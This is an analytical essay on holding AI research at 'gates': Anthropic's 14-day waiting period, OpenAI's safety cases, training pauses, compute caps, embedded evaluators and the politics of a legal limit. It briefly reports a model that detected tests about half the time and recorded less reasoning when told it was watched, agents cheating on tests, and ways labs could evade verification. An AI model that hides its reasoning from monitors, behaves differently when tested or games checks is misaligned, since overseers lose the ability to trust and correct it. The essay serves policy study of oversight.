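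The developer could avoid part of this problem by making its quarterly figures comparable, for example by counting only errors found within 30 days of when they happened. It would also have to report how much the agents did and how much of that people or monitors examined, because a company can find fewer incidents by checking less. An auditor could check the entries that are too sensitive to publish.

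These records would omit errors that nobody found. To estimate how many there were, the developer would also have to publish the results of tests with planted faults. If it planted 50 faults every quarter and the share that reviewers found within a week rose from 60% to 80%, the rise would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The developer would have to keep making the faults harder to find as its agents improved, because reviewers who got better at catching the agents' earlier mistakes might still miss new ones.

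## The argument that research can be held at gates until people have checked it

Anthropic kept finishing new models while METR was still measuring how fast they improved, but it could have stopped and waited. The argument from gates is that the speed of research is a choice, so a developer that can't review its work fast enough can halt at a set point until the reviewers catch up, or a government can make it halt.

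The other three arguments depend on assumptions about AI that may prove false. Compute may not be scarce enough, tests may share a flaw, or AI critics may miss the same errors as the systems they check. A gate could still work even if all three arguments failed, because reviewers could take as long as they needed. But this requires the people running the research to be willing to wait, or someone to be able to make them wait.

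### Where to put a gate

A developer can put a gate before a training run, before a new model starts doing research, or before release. A gate before training gives reviewers a last chance to check the data, the grading code and everything else that will shape the model, while an error is still in one place and easy to correct. A gate before research holds back a finished model until people have studied it, so that a flawed one doesn't write the code and data for its successor. A gate before release protects customers and the public.

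A release gate on its own doesn't restrict a lab's internal research. If a lab finishes a new model every 13 weeks and keeps each one from the public for six months, a model may already have helped to build two more generations by the time customers get it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count longer holds before release as slowing AI down, because capabilities keep growing in the meantime. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter essay. The company says it probably lost a good part of its lead as a result, but a hold on release doesn't stop a company's own researchers from using the model.

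Some gates open after a fixed wait, which is easy to define but ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Others open only when the developer meets a condition, such as passing an audit. A condition can require a particular result, but someone has to judge whether the developer has met it.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the best-known case for gates in two essays. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He was worried that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and by the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage only because the agents weren't very capable. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

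Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

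Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to pace the frontier as a whole. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the last element would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still rejects a full pause, which he thinks is infeasible. He also thinks it is undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

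The speed limit would be a fixed waiting period before a new model may help build more capable ones. Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities and last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop from running out of control while people study the new model.

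As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. He says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. The company has also said it may require human approval for some research decisions, which would put a gate inside the research as well as between models.

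Anthropic has also put a gate before training. It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

### Safety cases and pauses

OpenAI has argued for conditions that must be met before work continues, instead of fixed waiting periods. In September 2026, it called for safety cases before frontier training continues. The same month, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

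OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

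Unlike a fixed wait, a safety case at least addresses whether it is safe to continue. But the answer depends on the kind of overall judgement that Bowkis and colleagues think people get systematically wrong. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks safety cases are currently the wrong basis for slowing down. He also doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls about blocking models, given the current science of risk assessment.

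The pauses of 2026 show how companies have handled such judgements so far. In August, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. Fortune (2026) describes a pause in training as a response to the Hugging Face attack, while 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) links the pause of the biggest run to the discovery that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI tightened its security, ran more safety tests, and restarted the run on 28 August.

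According to 80,000 Hours, the testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If that account is right, the testers had time to check the model, but their answer didn't affect whether OpenAI released it.

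In September, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. It is now holding back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, and delaying pretraining until it is satisfied with its own progress. In each case, the company that wanted to continue also decided when it was safe to do so.

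### How much a waiting period slows research

Suppose that a lab needs *c* days to build its next model once the latest one is at work, and that every generation must wait *w* days for the last. The time between generations grows from *c* to *c* + *w*, so the pace falls by

*w / (c + w)*

| Cycle without a wait | Cut from a 14-day wait | Cut from a 60-day wait | Cut from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
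| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

The same wait slows research proportionally more as research speeds up. Anthropic's 14 days would hardly slow a lab that takes half a year on each model, but would slow a lab on a 30-day cycle by about a third. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, even if AI systems did all the work in between instantly. This limit is firmer than the one set by scarce compute, which a company can raise by buying more chips. A compulsory wait would also rule out Ord's scenario of infinite growth in a finite time, though each generation could still be a bigger jump than the last.

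These figures are based on research stopping during the wait. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model. If that model works half as fast as the new one, a lab on a 90-day cycle does 30 days' worth of research during a 60-day wait and needs only another 60 days to finish. A generation then takes 120 days instead of 150, and the pace falls by 25% instead of 40%. If the previous model is 80% as fast, the pace falls by only about 12%.

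The limit of six generations a year can fail for the same reason. On a 30-day cycle, an older model that is 80% as fast would finish the research for the next generation in under 38 days, more than three weeks before the 60-day wait ends. The lab could then build the successor without using the model it is holding back. To keep the limit, a law would also have to bar the lab from starting the successor.

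Even so, a wait helps with oversight. Every model doing research will have been available for study for at least 60 days, however fast the research goes. Whether 60 days is enough depends on how long it takes to detect a flaw. Anthropic's 14 days would cover the nine-day lag in the Hugging Face case. Measured from when the behaviour emerged, however, the lag was longer than 60 days, and only the 90-day wait would have been long enough. A flaw may also stay hidden throughout the wait if nobody gives the model the long, realistic tasks that bring it out.

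Lifland has modelled the effect in more detail. He estimates that if every incremental improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay got more press attention than the 14-day rule, but he puts its effect at only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions.

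elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare rules of this kind with a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making models more capable. They think a cap is about as good or slightly better, and would prefer to use both, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag has more lasting benefits. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A cap would also reduce the amount of work that needs reviewing, which a waiting period doesn't necessarily do.

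### Whether anyone uses the time

A developer could observe a waiting period without reviewing anything. Amodei accepts that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time well. So far, the evidence from Anthropic concerns security. The company says the pretraining delay helped it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work is valuable and makes models harder to steal or tamper with, but it isn't the same as checking whether the research behind the next model is sound.

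The lab described earlier makes 800 consequential changes a week and can review 400, so about 5,100 go unreviewed over a 90-day cycle. If research then stops completely, reviewers need another 90 days to clear the backlog. A 60-day pause would leave about 1,700 changes unreviewed, and a 14-day pause would leave about 4,300.

But if the researchers keep using the older model and produce even half as many changes as usual, 400 new ones arrive every week. The reviewers can then only keep up with the new work, so the backlog never shrinks. How much the wait helps oversight therefore depends largely on what the rest of the lab does in the meantime.

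A developer could instead keep the gate closed until its reviewers have cleared the backlog or, as with comprehension audits, until somebody can explain the work. This gives the developer a reason to hire more reviewers and buy better tools, because research can resume sooner if the review finishes sooner, whereas under a fixed 60-day wait it would gain nothing by finishing the review in 40 days.

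A developer in a hurry might lower the standard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi has a similar worry about the risk reports and tests in Amodei's plan. The major labs already test their models, and he doesn't see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game.

### Whether outsiders can verify a wait

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic could know whether the pretraining delay happened. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The essay concedes that the company probably did delay something, because its prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

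The 14-day rule is even harder to verify, because a training run uses many chips for a long time, while a researcher can get a useful idea from a new model in a single conversation. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say whether anyone checks the 14 days, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log.

Amodei's answer is to embed outside evaluators in each company with roughly the same access as employees. He calls this the key step in making any slowdown commitment verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI has made the same commitment. thezvi thinks both companies' efforts are useful but fall short of the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator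 who sees only some of the projects can't rule out that the new model is being used on the others.

Records of computing power could help fill the gap. Larsen and Dean want every company to disclose how it divides its compute and an independent auditor to verify the figures. The company would log each job, including its chip-hours and the model it used, so an auditor could look for jobs that ran a new model too early. Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in supplements to the proposal that the basic method wouldn't withstand companies trying hard to get round a slowdown, but argue that further measures could keep the error to around 6%.

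Even with complete records, an auditor would have to decide which jobs break the rule, because the line between safety and capability work is unclear. Suppose a team uses the new model to stop agents from cheating on their tests. The work makes the agents more trustworthy, so it seems exempt, but agents that solve problems instead of faking solutions are also more capable. Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety and which as capability.

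Dropping the exemption would remove the ambiguity, but it would also keep the new model from helping with its own evaluation and with the tools that reviewers need. It might be better to require teams to state before each job why it is exempt, and to let an embedded evaluator reject the claim. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which jobs are exempt. Disputes would remain, but the company would no longer settle them alone.

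Gates that depend on a capability threshold can also close too late if people are slow to recognise that a model has reached it, just as Anthropic was slow to notice its own acceleration. A wait that starts late can't undo the research the model has already helped with. Amodei's waiting period has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide whether a model has "significantly greater capabilities" or advances the frontier. A developer could improve a model in many small steps and say that none of them was significant.

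elifland and romeo describe a version that avoids most of this. Under a two-month lag, say, a company may use only models that are at least two months old to do AI research. Nobody has to measure how capable a model is, since the rule needs only the date on which the company finished it. The company might still dispute whether a small update makes a new model, but that is easier to settle than whether the update crossed a threshold.

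### Rivals who do not wait

Competition is the most serious objection to voluntary gates. 80,000 Hours argues that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker points out that Google has released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October.

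The companies' own rules have changed to allow for this. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor. Such a pledge is weakest when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to skimp on review.

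Amodei replies that good practices can spread through competition too. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to match the commitment on embedded evaluators suggests that one company's example can influence another. But evaluators don't stop a company from working, so they are much easier to adopt than a waiting period.

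For that reason, people who want gates usually ask for a law. If every frontier lab in the country has to wait 60 days, none loses ground to the others by waiting. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI says shared standards are essential to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in the summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development.

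An American law wouldn't bind China, though. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and said every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei accepts in his September essay that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own.

Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which matters more as computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal better methods from American labs. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven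 months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely.

Another obstacle is deciding how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Pushing recursive self-improvement harder is one way to extend the lead, so a government that waits for a comfortable lead may speed up the process it hopes eventually to control.

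ChinaTalk's analysis also suggests that the gate which best protects the American lead over China is the least useful one for oversight. Holding models back from release probably preserves the lead, since Chinese labs have less to copy. A waiting period restricts the use of AI in AI research, which would give up part of the lead, though probably not all of it. A government that worries mainly about China will therefore be tempted to hold back releases and leave internal research alone.

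### Opponents of a legal limit

Some of the most powerful people in the debate oppose any slowdown. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and the Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips most developers use to train their models, also opposes slowing down. Trump's opposition is the bigger obstacle because he could veto a bill. But in September he also signed a voluntary accord with the largest companies, which Amodei says calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators, so he seems more willing to accept checks than delays.

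Others distrust whoever would control the gate. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials with the power to switch it off. He also thinks such rules help large companies, which can afford the lawyers, to shut out smaller ones. A fixed waiting period is harder to abuse than most alternatives because every company waits the same number of days and officials have little to decide. The agency's power to extend the wait and the government's power to block particular models are much easier to misuse. Lifland expects bad decisions but would still rather give the government that power than leave companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests.

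There is also a safety argument against waiting. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI, though he adds that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amodei's waiting period partly meets the concern, since a new model could work on security from the first day and would be kept out of only the research that makes its successors more capable.

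Anthropic's position on how much power the government should have is less clear than the essays suggest. Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing for risks including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, which Anthropic was promoting to Congress in October, that would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department could do so only if there was an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A backlog of unread changes to the next model's training code would never meet that standard. A waiting period would not require proof of imminent harm, but Amodei's essay names no bill that contains one and no member of Congress who would sponsor such a bill.
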